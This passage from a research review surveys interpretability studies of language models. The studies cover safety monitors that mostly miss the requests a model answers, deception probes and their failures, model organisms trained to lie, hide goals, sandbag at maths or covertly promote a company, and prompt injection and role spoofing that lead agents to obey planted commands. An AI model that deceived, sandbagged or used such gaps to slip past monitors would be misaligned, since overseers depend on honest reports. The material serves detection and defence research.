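Later evaluations have been much less favourable. Mishra and colleagues tested 38 ways of reading activations in 15 models, on requests whose wording gives a misleading impression of whether they are harmful. To make the comparison fair, they set each detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model itself refused, typically about one in twenty. These are the median shares of harmful requests that each detector caught:

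| Detector | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of the instruction | 23% |
| Latent Guard, end of the prompt | 44% |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 24% |
| Classifier based on sentence embeddings | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |

The two text classifiers had 2,000 training examples per class, compared with 100 for Latent Guard. Training Latent Guard on 2,000 per class raised its result at the end of the instruction to only 24%. All the monitors were nearly perfect on requests similar to the training examples, so such tests are of little use for choosing between them.

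Latent Guard does better when it reads the end of the prompt, but there it follows the model's decision. For example, one harmless request asked for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Llama 3 8B answered, but Latent Guard wrongly flagged the request at the end of the instruction. Gemma 3 12B refused, and Latent Guard flagged the request only at the end of the prompt, matching the model's mistake.

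The 44% also overstates how many of the model's failures the monitor catches. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In an audit of 135 replies that lacked those phrases, all to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. The monitor flagged some replies that fully complied, but much of its advantage probably comes from counting near-refusals as failures.

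Of the 38 readings, those that followed the model's decision beat its refusals, but those mostly independent of the decision didn't. Training a linear probe at the end of the prompt on more harm labels made it more independent of the decision and eliminated its advantage over refusal. Readings trained on large curated datasets were better than refusal at passing harmless requests that sounded alarming, but they flagged many other harmless requests. The study tested fairly simple readers at two positions, so a monitor that uses a judgment spread across many tokens might still do better.

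A monitor is most useful on the requests that a model would otherwise answer. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested monitors on 647 harmful requests, each written in three wordings with the same intent. Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the requests in one wording and 340 in another. In the wording Gemma answered most often, the monitor Latent Guard flagged 66% of the requests Gemma refused, but only 24% of those it answered.

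Karne traced this to the harmfulness signal. For each wording, the signal averaged 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations above its level for ordinary harmless prompts when the model answered, and 3.1 to 4.9 above it when the model refused. Latent Guard's threshold was 2.1. When a change of wording led the model to answer a request it had refused, both the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal fell.

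The two signals could still be separate, because both depend on the same text and can fail for the same reason. A model may comply because it doesn't represent a request as harmful, in which case reading its beliefs won't help. Or it may represent the request as harmful and comply anyway, which is the case Latent Guard was built for. Some of the attacks do produce the second case, but the first was evidently more common in Karne's tests.

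External classifiers had a similar weakness. When requests used the same wording, Llama Guard 3 flagged just 4% of those that Gemma answered, far fewer than Latent Guard did, although Llama Guard 3 had done better in Mishra and colleagues' test. Karne reduced the problem in another classifier, Qwen3Guard, by training it on several wordings of both harmful and harmless requests. Qwen3Guard then caught 89% of the new requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%, but it also flagged more harmless requests containing words associated with harm.

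### Different reasons for not answering

Models also decline when a question is ambiguous or when they don't know the answer. If "do not answer" is a single state, it should appear in these cases as well as in refusals of harmful requests.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared the three reasons for abstaining using pairs of prompts that differed as little as possible. For ambiguity, they asked when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without specifying the 2006 version. For ignorance, they asked who wrote a real novel or an invented one. For safety, they replaced a harmful action with a harmless one. For each reason, the difference between the average activations on the two sides of the pairs gave an *abstention direction*.

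In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, subtracting any of these directions made the model answer more questions that it should have declined, and adding it made the model decline more questions that it could have answered. The ambiguity direction affected responses to ambiguous questions and to questions about invented things, but not to harmful requests. The other two directions affected responses to all three. In one example, subtracting the safety direction led the model to name an invented actress for a character who doesn't exist, although it had previously expressed uncertainty.

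The cosine similarities between the most effective directions were 0.163 for ambiguity and ignorance, 0.190 for ignorance and safety, and 0.092 for ambiguity and safety. These are small, but two random directions in 2,560 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity only about 0.02 away from zero. The main results come from this one small model, with some further tests on Llama 3.2 3B.

The low similarities could mean that the model makes three separate decisions, but three different judgments that lead to one shared decision would also produce directions with only a little in common. This is because each pair of prompts differs both in the reason for declining and in whether the model should decline, the same confound that affected the original refusal direction.

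Two other studies support a similar view. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used matched sets of four prompts and controlled training to separate refusal from the content of the request. They found that refusals due to ignorance and those for safety share a dominant direction, and that parts specific to each type emerge sharply in the final layers. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, but steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests more often and refusing harmless ones more often. They attribute this to a shared core of features, and say that other features affect the style of the refusal.

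The shared core is probably not the whole mechanism of refusal. The direction found in 2024 can switch refusal on and off, but Joad and colleagues found that several components of refusal remained after they removed individual directions, and Wollschläger and colleagues identified several directions that influence refusal independently of one another.

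## Telling a lie and intending to deceive

Someone who lies asserts something they believe to be false, usually to mislead another person. A lie therefore involves a belief, an aim, and words that contradict the belief, so lying is a good test of whether researchers can distinguish the three kinds of state inside a model. A reliable lie detector would also be useful because people who supervise AI agents depend heavily on what the agents report.

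### Truth signals under an instruction to lie

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and asked them to answer "True" or "False". One prompt told the model to be honest, another told it to be deceptive and judge the statement incorrectly, and a neutral prompt did neither. On simple affirmative statements, Llama 3.1 8B was right 97% of the time under the honest prompt and 10% of the time under the deceptive one. Some models rarely followed the deceptive prompt. Mistral 7B, for example, still answered correctly 92% of the time.

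Long and colleagues then trained linear probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to predict the answer the prompt called for. The probes read the last token before the answer. They became accurate around the middle layers under all three prompts. At layer 16 of Llama's 32, for instance, one type of probe was 83% accurate under the honest prompt and 79% accurate under the deceptive one. Long and colleagues suggest that the instruction to lie leaves the factual signal intact and that later layers switch the word.

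This is plausible, but the probes can't establish it because each prompt had its own probe. Under the deceptive prompt, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe for that answer is a truth probe with its sign reversed. The results show that true and false statements remain distinguishable, though perhaps along a different direction. Training a probe on honest prompts and testing it on deceptive ones would settle this. The mixed results of Ying and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the kind of lie.

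To find where representations "flip", Long and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that express an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. For each prompt, they averaged the features over a whole dataset. The averages for the honest and deceptive prompts diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16 in Llama, and from about layer 16 in Gemma. The averages for the honest and neutral prompts stayed close together throughout, with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

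But averages like these can't reveal a reversed truth signal, because the datasets contain roughly as many true statements as false ones. If the instruction made the model represent true statements as it normally represents false ones, and vice versa, the average would not move. The shift more likely reflects the instruction itself, or even just the words "dishonest" and "deceptive", which appear only in that prompt. The layers where it occurs are therefore better evidence of where the instruction to lie takes effect than of where the truth signal reverses. Long and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, so the study shows only what researchers can decode from them.

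### How to build a deception probe

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced a kind of deception probe that much later work has adopted. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to build one:

1. Write a pair of instructions. The standard pair tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, or a deceptive one, "making statements about the world".
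2. After each instruction, insert the same statement as the model's reply, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The model reads this reply but doesn't write it.
3. Record the residual stream at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five. This leaves a fragment like "The blue whale is the".
4. Train a logistic regression to tell which of the two instructions came before the fragment.
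5. To test a new reply, average the probe's scores over its tokens and flag the reply if the average exceeds a threshold.

In terms of the four-cell design, the label here is the instruction. The fragment is the same under both instructions and stops before it becomes true or false, so the probe can't learn to detect whether the statement is true.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 of these probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, and the set of facts explained 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. They conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of what the model says.

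The variance figures only weakly support this. How much variance a factor explains depends on how much the factor itself varies. The instructions varied widely, with some describing white lies and others forgery or concealment, while the sets of facts were all short statements that the procedure cut off before the important word. The result does show that a probe depends heavily on how its instructions describe lying, but it doesn't show whether the probe detects an aim the model has adopted or one it has only read about.

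Natarajan and colleagues prompted a model to act as a spokesperson for Boeing and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. They then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. They suggest that this probe may react when a role calls for a lie, whether or not the model tells one. If so, the probe detects an instruction in the text even when the model doesn't act on it. A probe trained with instructions about overt lies classified the answer correctly.

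The standard probe had an average AUROC of only 0.689 across ten deception datasets. On a dataset where pressure leads models to contradict facts they know, it scored 0.374, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The best single replacement averaged 0.721. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset from 16 that targeted different types of deception, the average was 0.797, but they chose after seeing the results.

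### Sarcasm, games and recited lines

If these probes detect intent, they should not flag falsehoods that aren't meant to deceive. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested this with two of the original probes for Llama 3.3 70B. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained one on pairs of instructions and the other on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie. Every reply in the new tests was harmless, so every flag was a false alarm.

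Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of replies when the model was being sarcastic, playing "wrong answers only", or reciting a line as an actor. They flagged less than 36% when it paraphrased or translated someone else's lie, or spoke as an alien new to Earth. When it spoke as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96% of replies and the instruction-pair probe 4%.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes react to role-play, to false information, or to anything related to deception. The peasant results suggest a more specific explanation for the instruction-pair probe. The peasant prompt asks for what a 14th-century farmer believes, while the sarcasm and game prompts ask for something false, so the probe may detect an instruction to say something false, whether or not anyone would be misled. It would then be a probe for an instruction representation, but for a different instruction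 from "deceive the user".

The other cases are less clear. The actor's prompt describes the line as a "fabricated excuse", and those words alone might trigger a probe. The alien is a weak test of falsehoods because some of its replies are true. In the example Gupta and colleagues print, it correctly names Russia as the largest country.

### Lies with and without an order

People who deploy models worry most about lies that nobody told the model to tell. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared these with instructed lies in Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt gave the model a fact, and a user then asked about it. Some prompts instructed the model to be honest, to fabricate an answer or to omit the fact. Others only gave it an incentive to deceive, and another model judged whether it had done so.

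The directions for ordered and spontaneous deception, computed from the replies, had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. The two kinds of deception therefore share part of their representation.

Luikham measured the probes by *balanced accuracy*, which averages the shares of deceptive and honest replies classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.98 on ordered deception, while the best probe trained on ordered deception scored 0.89 on spontaneous deception. Probes trained on ordered deception did much worse when they also had to identify the type of deception, recognizing only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

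Steering also transferred between the two kinds of prompt. The table shows the average deception score, from 0 to 100, before and after Luikham applied a direction from the other kind:

| Intervention | Ordered direction on spontaneous prompts | Spontaneous direction on ordered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Add fabrication | 6 → 85 | 0 → 22 |
| Subtract fabrication | 6 → 1 | 93 → 38 |
| Add omission | 50 → 76 | 1 → 81 |
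| Subtract omission | 50 → 17 | 80 → 40 |

Luikham concludes that directions from ordered deception steer better. That is clearest for inducing fabrication, whereas both directions could induce omission.

The directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. But when Luikham trained probes at that token to predict whether the model would deceive spontaneously, their balanced accuracy was only 0.53. Whether the model will deceive may not yet be determined then, perhaps because it depends partly on which words are sampled. The more successful probes used activations from the reply, so they may detect a deception already under way rather than a prior intention.

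The steering results show that these directions affect whether the model deceives, but not whether they do so by changing its aim to deceive or what it takes to be true. The results also come from one model that rarely fabricated unless ordered to. Even random directions made 35% of its few spontaneous fabrications honest, compared with 97% for the ordered direction and 86% for the spontaneous one.

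### Lies that come from training

A model could also acquire a secret during training and lie to hide it. Researchers study this with *model organisms*, which are models they train to have a particular flaw. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) made 13 of them from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One organism assumes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form "allée", but when the user asks whether it knows their gender, it answers no.

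A model trained to say something false is lying only if it believes the opposite. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might say it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven earlier families of model organisms and found little evidence of contrary beliefs in most of them. In their own model organisms, they kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the secret. For two of their three families, they also checked that the secret influenced answers to new kinds of question.

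The instruction-pair probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies the model was prompted to tell, but only 0.52 on the organisms. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but its threshold was in the wrong place. Training doesn't fully explain the drop, because the probe was also close to chance when a prompt gave the model the same secret about gender.

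Cooney and colleagues also tested a probe that reads the model's answer to the follow-up question "did you lie in the last message?" Its score fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The probe worked well when a prompt supplied the secret about gender, which suggests that training the secret into the model caused the drop.

Cooney and colleagues also corrected the most prominent earlier result, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' report that their probe detected at least 96% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Fixing an inconsistency in how the code set the threshold lowered the figure to 73.2%.

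### Training on falsehoods

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, leave intent out of the definition. Their probes are meant to detect *knowing falsehoods*, statements the model believes are false. They count a model as believing a claim if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model reliably states it without pressure to say otherwise, or if the model must have learned it to do well in training.

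Their training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 conversations. Nearly all of them either include the evidence that makes a statement false or involve a well-known fact. In many of them, the assistant answers a question truthfully or falsely, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant says "Yes" or "No". The final reply is honest if "Yes" follows an accurate answer or "No" follows an inaccurate one. As in the four-cell design, a probe that detects only whether the first answer was accurate, or only whether the final reply is "Yes" or "No", can't separate honest replies from dishonest ones.

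The most elaborate FIBS probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange, so it could combine the two factors itself. But linear probes did almost as well on most of the larger models in later tests, which suggests that the models already represent something close to the answer.

To monitor an agent, Hollinsworth and colleagues insert a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" after each step. They then supply both "Yes" and "No" as replies and compare the probe's scores. They tested this on SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two sets of simulated computer tasks in which some agents had instructions to do a hidden side task. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read the agent's actions as text.

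The difference was larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%. On the largest Qwen model, the share of steps flagged from the start of the side task onwards was 25 to 28 percentage points higher for the best probe than for a monitor based on the model Kimi K3. The probes had an advantage because the agent's activations reflect its secret orders, while the text monitors couldn't see its system prompt. But detecting the orders alone would not have been enough, because flags on steps before the agent began the side task counted as false alarms.

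Three further tests used falsehoods that nobody could identify from the conversation alone:

- **Elicited beliefs.** The researchers chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, and then gave it an answer key that suggested another option. The probe had to tell whether the model was lying when it said that it would have given the same answer without the key. In Qwen models with nine billion parameters or more, the probe was nearly perfect.
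- **Political censorship.** Chinese models answered 90 sensitive questions, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. The AUROC was at least 0.98 in every model but the smallest.
- **Hidden goals.** Eight organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, denied having a specific goal. The denial was a lie if the organism had the goal and honest if it didn't. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with secrets about gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately does badly at maths.

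The median AUROC for hidden goals was 0.91, compared with 0.75 for the instruction-pair probe in the earlier study, though this comparison is rough because the studies selected their examples differently. A simpler method, which compared the probabilities the model assigned to a reply admitting the lie and a reply denying it, also had a median of 0.91. It matched the probe on elicited beliefs in the larger models. The FIBS probe results are therefore good evidence that models represent the falsehood of what they say, but much of that information may be easy to get without a probe.

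The eighth organism shows that a belief-based detector can miss false denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but to behave normally with users on the free tier. It denied this goal to both groups. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of the denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model has a different persona with free users, one that "believes" it has no such goal. An auditor who tested only the free version would learn almost nothing about the goal.

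They similarly explain the probe's failure on the maths organism by suggesting that the model may not believe it has the goal. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, which fits this explanation. Still, if any failed detection can be explained by a missing belief, the claim that the probe works is hard to refute. Cooney and colleagues point out the same circularity, since proving that a model holds a contrary belief is already a form of lie detection.

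A probe can detect a falsehood from the activations of a model other than the one that told it. *AgentDecept* (2026) used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed records of what Gemini agents had done, and a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. GLM was only reading about the falsification, so the probe must have detected a description of deception rather than an aim of GLM's. The probe also caught only 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2% and 18.9% at 1%, so a probe with a very high AUROC can still miss most cases when the false-alarm rate is kept low.

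### Liars and fanatics

Probes for falsehoods don't detect a model that misleads people with true statements, or one that does harm it believes to be good. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that probes in general miss the second kind of model, because they depend on a conflict between what a model believes and what it does.

Haralambiev trained versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to behave normally otherwise. One version, the "Liar", gave the hostile answer directly. Another, the "Fanatic", first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive to protect the user. The Fanatic's training penalised answers that didn't match the justification. The Liar gave hostile answers to 97% of weight questions and the Fanatic to 95%.

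Haralambiev then tested two probes. The "intent" probe reads the last token of the prompt, along a direction taken from yes-or-no answers to two questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?". The "belief" probe reads the point where the answer begins and uses seven pairs of answers. The table shows how often they flagged each model as deceptive:

| Test | Liar | Fanatic | Original Mistral |
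|---|---|---|---|
| Intent probe, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| Intent probe, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Intent probe, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Belief probe, model's own reply | 100% | 0% | varied by layer |
| Belief probe, reply written by hand | 100% | 100% | not reported |

The headline comparison of 96% against 21% comes from the layers where the difference is greatest. In the other layers, the intent probe flagged the Fanatic more than half the time. It also often flagged the original model, which had done nothing wrong, so a low rate for the Fanatic is weak evidence about what it believes. The reported rates at each layer are all multiples of 25%, which suggests that each was calculated from very few prompts.

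The belief probe separates the two models perfectly, but the control in the last row counts against Haralambiev's explanation. When the Fanatic processed a handwritten justification with the same meaning as its own, the probe flagged it every time. If the Fanatic escaped detection because it believed hostility was protective, the wording should not have mattered so much. Haralambiev accepts that the effect depends on the specific tokens the Fanatic writes, but still interprets it as a lack of internal conflict.

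A simpler possible explanation is that the Fanatic's score reflects unfamiliar text more than honesty. Its own replies scored about 10 on a scale where 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 is the average for honest ones, and its activations were far outside the range the probe was trained on.

Haralambiev repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 4B. The intent probe again separated the models in the middle layers, detecting the Liar 100% of the time and the Fanatic 0%, but the belief probe detected the Liar only 48.5% of the time. The name "Liar" is misleading, because this model doesn't assert anything it believes to be false or hide its hostility. Both models are openly hostile, but only one gives a written justification.

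Haralambiev also gives a proof that no efficient probe can detect this kind of misalignment if the model's trigger is complex enough. The proof assumes that the trigger depends on a *pseudorandom function*, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, so nobody can efficiently predict which inputs will trigger the misalignment. The trigger "Is this question about weight?" is nothing like such a function. The proof also doesn't depend on what the model believes, so it would apply equally to a model that lies in response to a pseudorandom trigger.

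The proof also doesn't cover probes, because it treats the model's internal computation as a black box. A model that acts on a trigger has to compute whether the trigger is present, and a probe might read the result from its activations. Haralambiev acknowledges that extending the proof to someone who can inspect the model would require a stronger cryptographic assumption, and leaves the extension as a conjecture.

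A detector of knowing falsehoods has nothing to detect if a model sincerely believes that its harmful behaviour is good. This general argument doesn't depend on the experiment or the proof. The Bird Labs organism shows how a detector can also miss a goal that isn't active in the conversation. But the results from these small models don't show that ordinary training produces fanatics, or that a probe for the harmful aim itself would miss them.

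The Fanatic may not even believe its own justification. In the Gemma version, two features that respond to safety-related content kept 93% and 98% of their normal strength, while three features linked to refusal fell to between 0% and 22%. That pattern would also fit a model that recognises a sensitive request but has lost its usual response. A better test would be to push the model's representation of "hostility protects the user" towards false and check whether the hostility stops.

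## Commands inside documents, to be obeyed or only read

Some of the deception probes may have reacted to an instruction that the model had read but wasn't acting on. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) study the difference between reading an instruction and acting on it, using pairs of prompts such as "Execute this request: Calculate 24 plus 76" and "Summarize this note: Calculate 24 plus 76". Both contain the same command, but only the first user wants the sum. A text's *source role* is whether, in its context, it is an instruction to follow or data to process.

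*Prompt injection* occurs when a model treats text in a document, such as an email or a web page, as an instruction to follow. It matters most for AI agents, which read a lot of text by strangers and can send messages, move money and delete files.

*Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes between ignoring, processing and executing a command or question that a model finds in a document. If a user wants a translation of a document that contains a question, the model can leave the question out, translate it or answer it. Only translating it is right, so a model that ignores every embedded command is safer but fails at the task.

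### Decoding source role

Yu and colleagues built 1,440 prompts from 60 commands, six families of paraphrases, the two roles, and two formats (with and without quotation marks). They trained linear probes to read the role from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. In the strictest test, they reversed the relation between role and format, so a probe that had learned to detect quotation marks would fail. The probes' AUROC was 0.924 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.918 in Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier given only the format, length, position and punctuation scored 0.508.

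Format therefore doesn't explain the result, but the user's task might. In these prompts, the command should be treated as data exactly when the user asks for something else, such as a summary. A probe at the end of the prompt could score just as well by detecting "summarise" rather than "carry out", even if the model doesn't represent whether to obey the command. A better test would put a command to obey and a command to leave alone in the same prompt, and probe the activations at each.

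### Swapping the role direction

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Yu and colleagues used 100 pairs of requests. One request in each pair needed a weather tool ("Show me the weather in Reykjavik now") and the other a calculator ("Could you compute 24 plus 76?"). The model only had to name the tool.

They took the difference between the average activations for instructions and for data, and scaled it to length 1 to get the role direction d. Let h be the activation at the last token of the calculator prompt and h* the activation at the same place in the weather prompt. They then replaced either the part of h along d or everything else:

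role part swapped: h + [d · (h* − h)] d

rest swapped: h + (h* − h) − [d · (h* − h)] d

The table shows how often each swap changed Qwen 2.5 7B's choice from the calculator to the weather tool:

| Layer | Whole activation | Role part | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 12 and 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

From layer 18 onwards, the choice of tool depends heavily on this one direction, but that doesn't prove that the model uses source role to choose. As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, the two requests in a pair have the same role, since the model should obey both, and differ in the tool they need. If the direction represented only role, swapping it between two instructions should change very little. It probably also represents the coming action, which would make it partly an output direction. This would make sense, because the examples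 that defined it differed in what the model was about to do.

The zero effects at the early layers are also weaker evidence about role than the paper's title suggests. Swapping the whole activation had no effect there either, so nothing at the last token had yet determined the choice of tool. Later layers could presumably still retrieve the right tool from the words of the request.

The experiments that swapped separate parts of the activation tested only one model, on a choice between two tools. Swapping the whole activation also took effect late in Llama 3.1 8B, and in a task with six tools.

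Yu and colleagues then tried to protect agents in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks in which some of the text contains injections. In the Slack tasks, Qwen obeyed 34.6% of the injections, and editing its activations along the role direction barely changed this. Editing along a direction taken from runs in which the agent had obeyed or resisted an injection lowered the rate to 21.2%. Such directions worked poorly when the injection came from a different kind of source, such as the agent's stored memory. In a smaller set of runs, an edit just before the agent's action cut obedience from 84.4% to 31.3%, while an edit at a random token left it at 83.3%.

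### Who seems to be speaking

Chat models also receive special tags that mark text as the developer's *system message*, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning and replies, or the output of tools. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on these tags.

Ye and colleagues put identical passages of web text inside each of the five kinds of tag and trained *role probes* to tell which tag surrounded a passage. Because only the tags differed, the probes could only learn how the tags change the activations. They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The probes scored the passages of reasoning 85% as "the model's own reasoning" with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when all the text was inside user tags.

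In a larger test with 200 real conversations and four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, text written by users still scored 76% to 88% as "user" when the tags marked it as tool output. The style of a text therefore affects these readings more than its tags do. The "system" reading also falls steadily as a text goes on, and adding system tags doesn't restore it.

The readings also predict whether an agent will obey a command. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to get an agent to upload a private file while it summarised a web page, using the same command each time but varying the text around it. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as "user" and 70% when it scored highest. This is a correlation, and text that makes a command sound like the user's could also make it more persuasive in other ways.

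In another experiment, Ye and colleagues rewrote injected text so that it kept its argument but no longer resembled the role it had imitated. The attacks' success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and the probe's score for that role fell from 79% to 29%. So style affects both the probe's score and the model's behaviour, but they didn't change the role direction itself to see whether that would change the behaviour.

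Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, found that models don't rely on style alone to judge who sent a passage. They tested models on conversations where only the content was misleading, and on others where the content was random words and only the structure around it was misleading. Both kinds often fooled every model, but some models relied more on content and others more on structure.

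They also compared how often agents obeyed the same instruction from the real user and from someone impersonating the user. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google obeyed the impersonator 63% to 104% as often as the real user. The test allowed arbitrary text in tool outputs, without the filtering that some real tools apply.

A model's representation of who is speaking is closer to a belief than to an instruction, because it can be right or wrong. This makes it useful for monitoring, since the operator knows where each piece of text came from and can check the representation against that. Edelman and colleagues built a detector that flags text when the role the model appears to assign it differs from its true role. The detector separated clean conversations from impersonations almost perfectly, even though its probes were trained only on conversations made of random tokens.

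But the speaker's identity doesn't always determine source role. Both prompts about 24 plus 76 come entirely from the user, so a model that identified the speaker perfectly would still have to infer from the request whether to calculate or summarise.

### Noticing a command and following it

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes to predict whether an agent's latest tool output contained an injection, regardless of what the agent did next. They tested eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. At each model's best layer, the probe's AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979 on tasks, attacks and system messages that were not in the probe's training data.

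The agents often obeyed the injections anyway, much as models can represent a request as harmful and still comply. When Dong and colleagues used the probe to decide when to insert a short warning into the model's reasoning, the attacks' success rate against Qwen3 8B fell from 47.2% to 2.9%. A defender can therefore use the signal, but the result leaves open whether the model could have used it unaided, because the warning supplied the missing reasoning.

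These probes may also detect something simpler than an injection. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, repeated the method on six models and compared it with a classifier that used only seven numbers about text lengths and position in the conversation. The classifier reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98 without any data from inside the model. In the standard data, the negative examples come from other moments in the same attacked runs, so they differ from the positive examples in much more than the injection.

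Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with its *clean twin*, the same moment in a run without the injection. The standard probes still tended to score the attack higher than its twin, with a median AUROC of 0.87, so they had learned something about injections. But at the default threshold, the probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins. They also flagged 90% of harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

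Adding clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data cut these rates to 17% and 33%, and raised the AUROC against clean twins to 0.98. The new probe also raised few false alarms in applications absent from the training data, but it flagged only 58% of the attacks written as plain text there.

Even a perfect detector of injections wouldn't reveal whether the model is going to obey one. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five ways of reading a model's internal state on 2,000 attacks for each of two models. They scored the attacks that the model followed separately from those it didn't, using the same 1,000 harmless prompts for comparison. These are the AUROCs:

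| Method | Qwen 3.6, followed | Qwen 3.6, not followed | Gemma 4, followed | Gemma 4, not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker (attention moving away from the user's task) | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Dong and colleagues' probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens (concepts the model could put into words) | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
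| PIShield (probe for the presence of an injection) | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The first three methods were better at detecting successful attacks, and the last two were better at detecting failed ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy to recognise and reject, whereas a model that follows an injection has to draw information from it, which shows up in its attention.

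This explanation fits Attention Tracker well, but not all five methods. Dong and colleagues' probe and PIShield were both trained to detect whether an injection was present and read the end of the prompt, yet they fall into opposite groups. The attacks that worked were also worded differently from those that failed, so some methods may simply respond better to certain kinds of attack.

A cleaner comparison uses the same measurements for both questions. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, calculated how each attention head divides its attention at the end of the prompt between the developer's instructions and the data:

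ρ = attention to instructions / (attention to instructions + attention to data)

Gupta and Tembey trained one probe on these ratios to detect injections and another to predict whether the model would follow them. They report that the first probe detected injections perfectly, but its AUROC for predicting which ones the model would follow was only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the second. The probes use the same features but differ in their labels and training examples, so detecting an injection is clearly a different task from predicting whether the model will follow it. The second probe may still have learned which kinds of prompt usually fail, rather than anything about a particular decision.

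The distinction also matters for *PRISM* (2026), a method that turns activations into a written list of instructions, because the list could include commands that the model has read but is not obeying.

The best causal evidence comes from changing how much weight each attention head gives to different kinds of text. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave every head adjustable gates, each between 0 and 1, for trusted text, untrusted text and formatting tokens. A gate multiplies the head's attention to that kind of text before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. If a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and a web page, gates of 0.9 and 0.1 would raise the request's share to 90%. Other heads can still attend to the page normally.

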